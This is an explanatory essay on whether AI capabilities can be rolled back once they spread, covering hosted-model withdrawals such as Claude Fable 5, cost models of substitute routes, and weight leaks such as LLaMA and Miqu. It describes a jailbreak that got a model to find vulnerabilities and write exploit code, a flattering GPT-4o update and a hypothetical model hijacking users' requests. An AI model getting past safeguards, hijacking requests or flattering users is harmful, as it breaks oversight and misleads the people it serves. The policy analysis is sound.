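# Can an AI capability be rolled back after it has spread?

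## What rolling back an AI capability would mean

Rolling back an AI capability means returning what people can do with AI to an earlier level after a new ability has come into use. The term comes from software, where a company that ships a faulty update reinstalls the previous version. An AI company can do the same on its own machines, but by then the ability may exist elsewhere. A competitor may sell a model that does the same job, someone may hold a copy of the original model's files, another developer may have trained a model on its outputs, and the research behind it may have been published.

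A capability gain is something people can do with an AI model that they could not do before, or could do only at much higher cost. Most real cases are of the second kind. For example, skilled people were finding security holes in software long before language models existed, but a model that finds them cheaply means more people can afford the work.

### The basic terms

Today's leading models are neural networks, programs built from many simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*, and training adjusts the weights over weeks or months until the outputs are good. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts. Running a finished model costs far less. Anyone who has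 the file of weights can run the model on suitable computers and can alter it.

A *hosted model* is one whose weights stay on machines the developer controls or contracts for. Customers reach it over the internet, through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets other programs send it requests). The developer can watch those requests, refuse them or switch the model off. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developer cannot switch off the downloaded copies, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional".

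*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images, and a criminal might use the same technique to train a model to stop refusing requests. *Distillation* trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student's developer needs enough of the teacher's outputs but doesn't need its weights.

*Unlearning* alters a trained model to remove a chosen piece of knowledge or skill, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. It is hard to tell from outside whether the skill is gone or the model has only stopped showing it. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe a gap between what a model does and what it could do. They trained models to imitate one that lacked the skill, and even these kept traces of it that an attacker could bring back out.

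### Four things a rollback can ask for

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes tests of a new model from the AI company Anthropic that can find flaws in software. The company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 on the same test. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked it to find a way of running their own code on someone else's machine, left it working overnight, and had a complete exploit the next morning. A full rollback of that gain would mean those engineers could do no more than they could with Opus 4.6.

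A fairly mild way for a developer to roll back a model is to stop serving it, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that rival models could find the flaws at issue. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists milder steps, such as restricting who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, with shutdown as the extreme case. Even after a complete shutdown, someone may still have a copy of the weights, such as a contractor who took one home on a disk.

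Deleting every copy would deal with that disk, provided someone finds it. The word "copy" causes trouble here. A search for files identical to the original will pass over a version that a user has fine-tuned, because its numbers differ, although it may find flaws just as well. The developer could truthfully announce that every copy of the original had gone while people went on using its descendants. (If deletion reached the descendants as well, there would be nothing left to use, and the next demand would have no work to do.)

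That demand is that nobody can use the remaining copies. It would be met if every surviving file, including those derived from the original, needed a key that the developer had destroyed. But a rival company could train its own model that finds the same flaws.

The hardest goal is to ensure that nobody can rebuild the ability. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, which emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, any model that becomes good enough at programming may learn to find flaws even if its developer doesn't intend it to, and preventing this would mean limiting programming ability itself.

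Whether an old ability matters less as better models appear depends on the ability. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), some dangerous abilities, such as reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability, do most of their harm once a model crosses a fixed threshold, and developers with small budgets may eventually cross the same threshold as hardware and methods improve. The paper acknowledges that other dangerous abilities don't follow this pattern. Finding software flaws seems to be a mixed case, since an old model will find fewer flaws in programs that a newer one has already cleaned up, but plenty of software never receives its updates.

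### The cost of the cheapest surviving route

Counting deletions or shutdowns is a poor guide to success. A developer that has destroyed 99 copies out of 100 may have achieved a great deal or almost nothing, depending on who can get at the last one. To a person who wants the ability back, what matters is the price of the easiest way left:

C = min(rival service, surviving copy, distillation, retraining from published methods)

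Each entry is the money, labour and machine time that person would need to regain the ability by that route. If a route is closed, its entry is infinite. A rollback works to the extent that it raises C, for the people it targets, above what they needed before the developer acted.

The alternatives to a withdrawn model can differ greatly in cost, as this example with invented round numbers shows. A criminal group wants to search one large program for exploitable flaws, which costs $1,000 on the developer's own service. After the developer withdraws the model, the group could pay $1,200 to a rival service, spend $3,000 running a leaked copy, distil a student model for $150,000, or train a new model from published methods for $10 million.

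| Routes closed after the withdrawal | Cheapest route left | C |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rival service | $1,200 |
| Copies, distillation, published methods | Rival service | $1,200 |
| Rival service | Surviving copy | $3,000 |
| Rival service, copies | Distillation | $150,000 |
| Rival service, copies, distillation | Retraining | $10 million |

In two of these rows, three of the four routes are closed. In one of them the group pays $200 more than it did at the start, and in the other it faces a bill ten thousand times as large. The routes also depend on one another. Distillation requires a teacher model, so once the rival service and the copies are gone, a student model can learn only from answers that somebody saved earlier. Distillation might then cost well over the $150,000 in the table.

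A route belongs in the formula only if it restores the ability in question, and people are likely to disagree about which real routes do. The security company AISLE tested small, cheap models on some of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's account of the test, reports that all eight models detected the flagship flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill). Whether this counts as a cheap surviving route depends on how much the models did themselves, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that they had detailed help, including which parts of the code to look at and a description of the flaw to look for.

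Searching without such hints is the expensive part. Carlini and colleagues paid just under $20,000 for the thousand runs that found a 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. So AISLE's small models are a cheap substitute for Mythos Preview in confirming a suspected flaw, but its tests don't show what it would cost to find one with them without hints. Anyone who quotes a value of C therefore has to say whether it covers confirming a suspected flaw or finding one.

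Money is also only one way to count. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies the same reasoning to time. In that model each actor *i* has several routes *j* to an adequate substitute, each route comes through at a random moment T_ij, and the actor gains access at the earliest of them:

T_i = min_j T_ij

If each route has a constant rate, λ_ij per year, and the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the average wait is one year divided by their sum. With invented rates of 2 for a rival service, 0.5 for a leaked copy, and 0.25 each for distillation and retraining, the sum is 3 and the average wait is four months. Closing the three slow routes lengthens it to six months, while closing the rival service alone lengthens it to a year. Closing the slow routes therefore has some value when waits vary by chance, though it would have none if the wait were simply the shortest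 of several fixed times. It is still not enough to make a rollback work if the fastest route stays open. Commey's assumption of independence rules out common shocks, such as a law that closes several routes at once.

The subscript *i* matters as much as the minimum, because some actors can regain an ability more easily than others. A state agency may be able to steal weights or distil a model, while a volunteer who maintains free software can do neither. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so after one year of restriction about 61 per cent of the attackers would have the ability back, against 50 per cent of the defenders. These rates are modelling assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. But as long as attackers find substitutes faster, restriction gives them more time with the ability than defenders get.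 Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything, because opportunistic misusers have hardly any other way to get the ability. Restriction removes nearly all of their gain, which may outweigh its other effects.

C also falls over time. Better training methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and better hardware lowers the cost further. If computing were the whole cost of retraining, the $10 million in the invented example would fall to $1.25 million within two years, even if nothing leaked. A rollback that closes every other route delays the group until it can afford to retrain, so the length of the delay depends on how far the cost must fall.

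Companies could abuse this measure. Suppose four companies each sell the same flaw-finding service for $1,200. If one withdraws, C stays at $1,200, so each can argue that its own withdrawal would be pointless, and all four keep selling. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same objection to judging new releases only against models already available: every release looks harmless beside the last one while the total risk climbs. Bengio and colleagues make the point about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. The objection is sound. C can predict what one closure will achieve by itself, but it doesn't justify any company's decision to keep selling. Closing all four services together might raise C enormously, and the right comparison is with the level of C before any of them began selling.

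### Harm already done, and changes of manner

Raising C does not undo what people did while C was low. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. If an attacker had compiled the same list, each entry would have remained useful after the model was withdrawn, until maintainers fixed that flaw. A model that finds flaws also helps with patching, so withdrawing it from everyone could slow the repairs.

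The industry also uses "rollback" for reversing a change in a model's manner, which is much easier than removing a capability. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to dampen the effect, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. It worked because the flattery was a default in one company's product, so changing the default ended people's exposure to it. OpenAI did not have to keep anyone from seeking flattery elsewhere, whereas the main concern with a flaw-finding model is people who deliberately seek out that capability.

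## Withdrawing a model that its developer hosts

OpenAI could undo its flattering update within a day because it controlled the machines that ran ChatGPT. Any developer that hosts its own model has the same control and can switch the model off or take milder steps. Milder steps do less harm to honest users but usually leave more of the capability available.

### Five kinds of correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts these options into five kinds. It covers only hosted models and takes much of its method from how companies respond to cyberattacks.

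| Correction | What the developer can do | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block a person or group, or admit only customers on an approved list | Those still admitted have the full ability |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour, of users, or of applications built on the model | Anyone can use the ability, but more slowly |
| Restrict abilities or features | Filter outputs, stop customers from fine-tuning, shorten the text the model can take in at once | Anything the filter allows or misses |
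| Restrict purposes | Ban high-stakes uses, cut the model off from web browsing and other tools | Permitted work, and forbidden work that nobody notices |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut the power, destroy the weights, or bar a relaunch until independent reviewers approve | Nothing on this service |

A cap on use can slow the use of any ability that takes many attempts. Anthropic's testers needed a thousand runs of Mythos Preview for the search that found the old OpenBSD flaw. With a limit of fifty runs a day for each customer, the same search would take twenty days, though someone with twenty accounts could finish it in one.

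Developers can also combine the corrections. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, ordinary customers lose the right to fine-tune a model while outside auditors keep that right.

### Who decides, and what customers fall back on

The paper divides a response into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Most of the hard choices should be made during preparation, since a company that waits for an emergency to decide who may switch off its main product will probably lose hours arguing about it. O'Brien and colleagues don't say who that should be, but they do say which decisions should be automatic. A filter has to act without waiting for a person, because blocking a user's account can't contain the design of a new pathogen once the user has read it and passed it on.

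Shutting down a whole model takes more judgment, and the people with the authority to do it may be out of reach. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a model begins hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team consults the company's written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The paper compares this shared authority to the cord that any Toyota production worker can pull to stop the line.

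Restarting something can take many more people than stopping it. When AstraZeneca paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials after a participant fell ill, it needed approval from regulators in five countries to resume one of them.

Customers need something to use while a model is withdrawn, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on a substitute with them beforehand and write it into the contract. The substitute might be the previous model, ordinary software or a human operator. An emergency service might keep its access through an approved list while everyone else loses theirs. The previous model may have the dangerous ability too, so the shutdown the paper describes can extend to earlier models.

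### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own account of what followed, explains that they share one underlying model but that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only a small number of organisations received Mythos 5, for defensive security work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for general use. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, as a margin of safety.

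Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards (a *jailbreak*). With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the next two days. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic says it received the formal order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

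Lutnick's order required government approval before any foreign national could use the models. It relied on export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. These controls also treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and it cut off access for everyone.

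The government asked the company to restrict which users could access the model, but the company shut it down entirely because it could not tell its users apart. O'Brien and colleagues had pointed to this difficulty in 2023. A developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but people who use the model through another company's application are harder to identify unless that company checks their identities and shares the data with the developer.

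Those other companies also had to act. GitHub added Fable 5 to its programming assistant, Copilot, on launch day and suspended the model on 12 June (GitHub, 2026). Copilot customers could still choose Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

After the shutdown, Anthropic still had the weights, and customers still had the code and answers they had collected over three days, which another developer could in principle use for distillation. Anthropic also had a record of what people had asked, because it keeps Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect misuse. A company can search such a record for earlier uses of a jailbreak, which helps somewhat with harm that a shutdown comes too late to prevent.

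Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes them as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had removed the models less than five hours after the order arrived, but restoring general access took more than eighteen days.

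Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier works in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure is for one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier works against jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

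### The government's reasons and its critics

Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic, so the main source for the government's case is what officials said afterwards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a public account by David Sacks, a White House adviser. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused, and the government then reluctantly issued the order.

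A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In the same article, an administration official complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic did know this, since it had acknowledged at launch that no safeguard was likely to be perfect, but it says the government had explicitly approved the release.

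The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, then learned that the company had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a further suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. This rests on one unnamed source, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it with the company.

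Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was meant to punish Anthropic or protect national security. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought its legal basis was very weak. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to some.

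Anthropic's warning is a good answer to a demand for perfect safeguards, and press accounts during the talks described officials insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. It is a weaker answer to a demand to fix one reported technique, because the company did that in under three weeks. The government then accepted a model that people could presumably still jailbreak in other ways.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that AI companies would become less open with the government about their models. People who report problems could also become less open. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its employees joked afterwards that their company had "snitched". Developers depend on outsiders to find weaknesses they have missed, and a partner that has seen a report lead to a model's withdrawal may hesitate to report another problem.

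### Whether the ability went away

The withdrawal ended access to Fable 5 completely and almost at once, but Anthropic's tests suggest that it did nothing to restrict the ability described in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model still available to GitHub's customers.

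If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 made the flaws hardly any harder to find. A customer who lost access on Friday evening could have found the same ones that night with Opus 4.8, on the same company's service. The new classifier has a similar gap. When it blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, so the 99 per cent figure describes only Fable 5's behaviour and doesn't measure whether the user gets the answer from Opus 4.8.

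Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. An administration official disagreed about rival models, telling Axios that they did not pose the same risk because they had not exceeded Mythos's level. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the official was talking about the most the underlying model can do, and Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Anthropic's tests covered only what Amazon's prompts had drawn out of Fable 5, which the company describes as routine defensive work.

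Their real disagreement is about how likely someone was to get from the small jailbreak to the full ability. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when it restored the model, and its testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one before the launch. While the model was offline, nobody outside Anthropic could look for one. That was a real benefit only if a universal jailbreak was within reach, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether one was. The loss to defenders is certain, since those who had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws went without it for at least two weeks.

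The government also put some pressure on rival services. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. That delayed a new competitor by a few weeks, but GPT-5.5 and the other models in Anthropic's tests had already been released.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people can find it. Such a scale might have prevented some of the confusion in June. But the comparison with existing tools has the usual weakness of measuring marginal risk, since the same jailbreak would score lower as rival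 models improved.

### What it cost customers

The withdrawal most directly affected people who had moved their work to Fable 5 in its first three days. GitHub's customers could choose another model from a menu, but switching is a nuisance for a programmer and a bigger problem for a business that has tested and adjusted its software around one model. The law firm Steptoe warned in *The Weekly Inference* against letting anything critical depend on a single tool or model. British hospitals had also been using Fable 5, according to the member of parliament Al Carns.

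Anthropic acknowledged that the restored model's new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, users were complaining of blocked coding tasks and refusals to answer basic biology questions. When a withdrawal ends in a stricter filter, it continues to affect ordinary users for as long as the filter stays strict.

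The effect on customers' later choices could matter more for rollback. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank says in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Martin Chorzempa, who studies technology and national security at the Peterson Institute, told the same outlet that the fear of losing access was a big advantage for open models. French politicians drew a similar lesson about depending on American companies, and there were renewed calls in Europe for home-grown AI. Customers who move to downloaded weights for this reason won't be affected by future withdrawals of hosted models, so a government that uses this power often may find that it covers less and less of what people use.

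In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that government actions of this sort could cost it revenue and disrupt its operations, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Dependence grows with use

O'Brien and colleagues expect withdrawal to become harder as more people adopt a model and put it to more sensitive uses, because customers, shareholders and possibly regulators will then press the developer to leave it running. They contrast this with two models that were withdrawn before much could depend on them. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which had turned abusive, after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, which made things up, after three days.

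Fable 5 was also withdrawn after three days, but Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and GitHub had begun offering it in products ranging from code editors to a phone app. A new model can now go straight into products people already use, so the number of days since launch is at best a rough guide to how much depends on it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o shows the effect of time better, because the company reversed course on it twice in 2025. The April rollback restored the version users were used to. In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where people had been using it for more than a year. Many objected strongly, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026.

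Users' habits favoured the rollback in April but worked against the withdrawal in August. The comparison is loose because in August OpenAI was replacing a product, not responding to an emergency. A company that believed its model was dangerous might resist complaints for longer, and a government order would leave it less room to give in. Still, the people who objected in August had a newer model available and wanted the old one anyway, so a capable substitute doesn't always remove the pressure to bring the old one back.

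Some of that pressure comes from users' personal attachment to a model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral for Claude 3 that about 200 people attended in a San Francisco warehouse that same August. Anthropic had announced the end of three Claude 3 models in May and shut off access two months later, so these users had time to prepare, unlike Fable 5's users.

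Businesses are more likely to cite their contracts. Many agreements for online services promise a minimum level of availability, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to exempt emergency withdrawals, so that penalties for downtime don't push them into relaunching a dangerous model. Without an exemption, a developer that promised 99.9 per cent availability over a year would be in breach after less than nine hours of outage.

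## Deleting weights after a leak or an open release

A developer can always shut down a model it hosts, although contracts and complaints can slow the withdrawal. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer can only try to persuade or force them to delete those copies. Someone may have leaked weights that the developer meant to keep private, or the developer may have published the weights itself and later regretted it.

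### Why copies outrun deletion

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices and some homes have, takes about 19 minutes.

If everyone who has the file keeps sending it to one more person, the number of copies doubles every 19 minutes. One copy becomes more than a thousand in ten rounds, or a little over three hours. Real sharing is less regular, because many people have slower connections and most don't pass the file on, but one enthusiast can supply hundreds of others.

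Suppose the developer asks every holder to delete the file, and each independently does so with probability 0.99, which is far better compliance than any real request is likely to get. With *n* holders, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99ⁿ.

| Holders | Time to reach that number by doubling | Chance that no copy survives | Copies expected to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 90% | 0.1 |
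| 100 | 2 hours 11 minutes | 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours 7 minutes | 0.004% | 10 |

If 1,000 people hold copies of the weights and each is independently 99 per cent likely to delete theirs, the chance that all of them do is about one in 23,000. Raising each holder's probability to 99.9 per cent increases that chance to only 37 per cent.

The assumption of independence could make the table's estimates too low or too high. If every holder obeyed a court order to delete the weights, the chance of complete deletion would be much higher than the table shows. But if 990 holders always comply and ten collectors never do, the average compliance rate is still 0.99 and the chance of complete deletion is zero. The second case is probably more realistic, since some people download a file because they expect it to disappear.

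Any remaining copies can also be copied again. Ten copies become more than a thousand after seven doublings, so if a developer takes a week to work through its list of copies, the early part of the list may be out of date by the end. The developer also can't easily confirm that it has deleted every copy, because it has no way to inspect drives that people keep offline.

Deletion has a reasonable chance of working only while few people hold the weights and the developer knows who they are. This is one argument for a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups. This works only if nobody in the early groups passes the weights on. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

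### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. The largest had 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, it outperformed OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a benchmark. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

The link was a torrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file also send pieces of it directly to others, so there is no central server for a copyright owner to shut down. CyberScoop reported that several torrents were soon available. Somebody proposed adding one to Meta's GitHub page for the model, beside the application form for researchers. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) quotes the proposal's title, "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently".

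Within days, Meta began asking websites to remove the model. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that GitHub told one user that Meta had requested a takedown, and that user's repository (a project page holding files) went offline. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, warned people against uploading the weights. Meta didn't deny the leak and told Vice that it still thought sharing models with researchers was the right policy.

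Meta (2023) sent GitHub a later notice on 20 March that named one repository, llama-dl, and alleged that most of its forks (other users' copies of it) infringed in the same way. GitHub applied this single notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The response was quick by the standards of copyright law, but it came more than two weeks after the leak. In that time, one person with a gigabit connection could have sent out a 140-gigabyte file about 1,300 times. GitHub also had no power over the torrents.

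In June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) said the full model was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". They asked what Meta had done to track the copies and requested its takedown notices. They also argued that Meta should have expected the leak because it had built so few protections into the release.

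By then other people had built on the weights, including the Stanford researchers who made the chatbot Alpaca. A Google engineer warned in a memo, leaked in May, that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open developers. Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* attributes those developers' rapid progress at the time to the LLaMA leak. Meta stopped trying to restrict such models to approved researchers and published the weights of later Llama models, which gave most people little reason to look for the leaked ones.

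### Miqu

Mistral, a French AI company, responded differently to a leak. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it took instructions in the same format as Mistral's models and performed unusually well. In some early tests it beat Mistral Medium, one of the company's strongest models, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

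Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mensch didn't demand a takedown but left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The page was still up when the article appeared.

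The leaked file was *quantised*, with each weight stored in fewer bits to save space. At four bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35, and its transfer time falls from 19 minutes to less than five. Within days another user had published an unquantised version, and a machine-learning scientist quoted by VentureBeat expected fine-tuned versions to follow. Searching for the original file would not have found any of these other versions.

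Mistral had also put a watermark in the file. A watermark can help a company identify which customer's copy leaked, and it may discourage future leaks, but a marked copy runs as well as an unmarked one.

Meta requested removals and Mistral did not, but both models stayed in circulation. Meta's requests may still have kept LLaMA from reaching many more people, but there is no public count of who had either model. Mistral also had less to lose, because Miqu was an old model trained from Meta's openly published Llama 2, and Mensch said the company had made good progress since.

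### Removals that prompted more copying

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing website Civitai announced that it would no longer host image-generating models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. The site deleted at least 50,000 such models. Users had organised to save them, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

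That is about a tenth of the number deleted, but it is a poor estimate of how many survived because it leaves out copies on private disks and other websites. It also doesn't measure how many people used the models before and after the move.

Civitai had given uploaders a short notice period, and the archiving effort sped up after the announcement. Notice helps customers of a hosted model because they can test a replacement before the old model goes. When users can download the model, notice also prompts them to copy it while they can. A website that wants a removal to last would do better to delete first and explain afterwards, although this is harsh on people whose models it removes by mistake.

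A large leak can easily happen by mistake. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included internal source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming tool. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found that a file in the release pointed to an archive of about 500,000 lines. Users copied it across GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

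The leaked Anthropic code was for the program through which programmers use Claude, although NDTV's *Anthropic Issues 8,000 Takedown Requests After Claude AI Source Code Leak* described it as the source code of the model itself. The leak exposed trade secrets, but it contained no weights, so it didn't give anyone a copy of the model's abilities. Anyone who wanted to use the tool as Anthropic built it still needed access to Claude on the company's servers, which Anthropic could refuse.

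Headlines reported that the takedown affected about 8,000 repositories, and Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, puts the number slightly higher. The repository Anthropic named belonged to a network of forks connected to its own public Claude Code page, so the notice unintentionally hit thousands of users who had copied material the company had published on purpose. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic counters massive code leak with 8000 copyright takedowns* reports that Anthropic withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 forks, a little over 1% of the repositories affected. GitHub restored the rest.

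One programmer used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages. The aim was to keep the information available without risking removal, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026). The rewritten version quickly became the fastest-downloaded repository in GitHub's history, according to the University of Hong Kong news item *Claude's code* (2026). A search for Anthropic's original code may therefore have missed the most popular surviving copy.

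### Whether a leading company has lost its weights

There is no publicly documented leak or theft of a leading developer's frontier weights in 2025 or 2026. Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. (LLaMA and Miqu got out through people who already had access, which is a different failure from a break-in.)

In April 2026, a group of users gained access to Anthropic's hosted Mythos model, reportedly by guessing its online location. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) called this a leak in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, but there is no report that the group copied the weights. Anthropic could end such access by blocking it.

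The nearest case in 2026 involved Fireworks AI, an American start-up, which discovered on 6 October that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. At first it said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. Later that month attackers got into its development machines through a breach at an outside cloud provider. On 10 November the company disclosed that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete sets of model weights, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*. An incomplete set normally won't run, and these weights did not come from a frontier laboratory. Still, the company took about a month to establish what intruders had reached, and a developer can't start tracking down a copy until it knows the copy exists.

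The lack of a documented theft is only moderately reassuring, because a spy agency that stole weights would have no reason to publish them, and the victim might not notice. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. They add that some of the necessary protections, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years. After a secret theft, few parties would hold the weights, which should make deletion easier, but a state that had stolen them would be very unlikely to delete them on request.

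### When the developer published the weights itself

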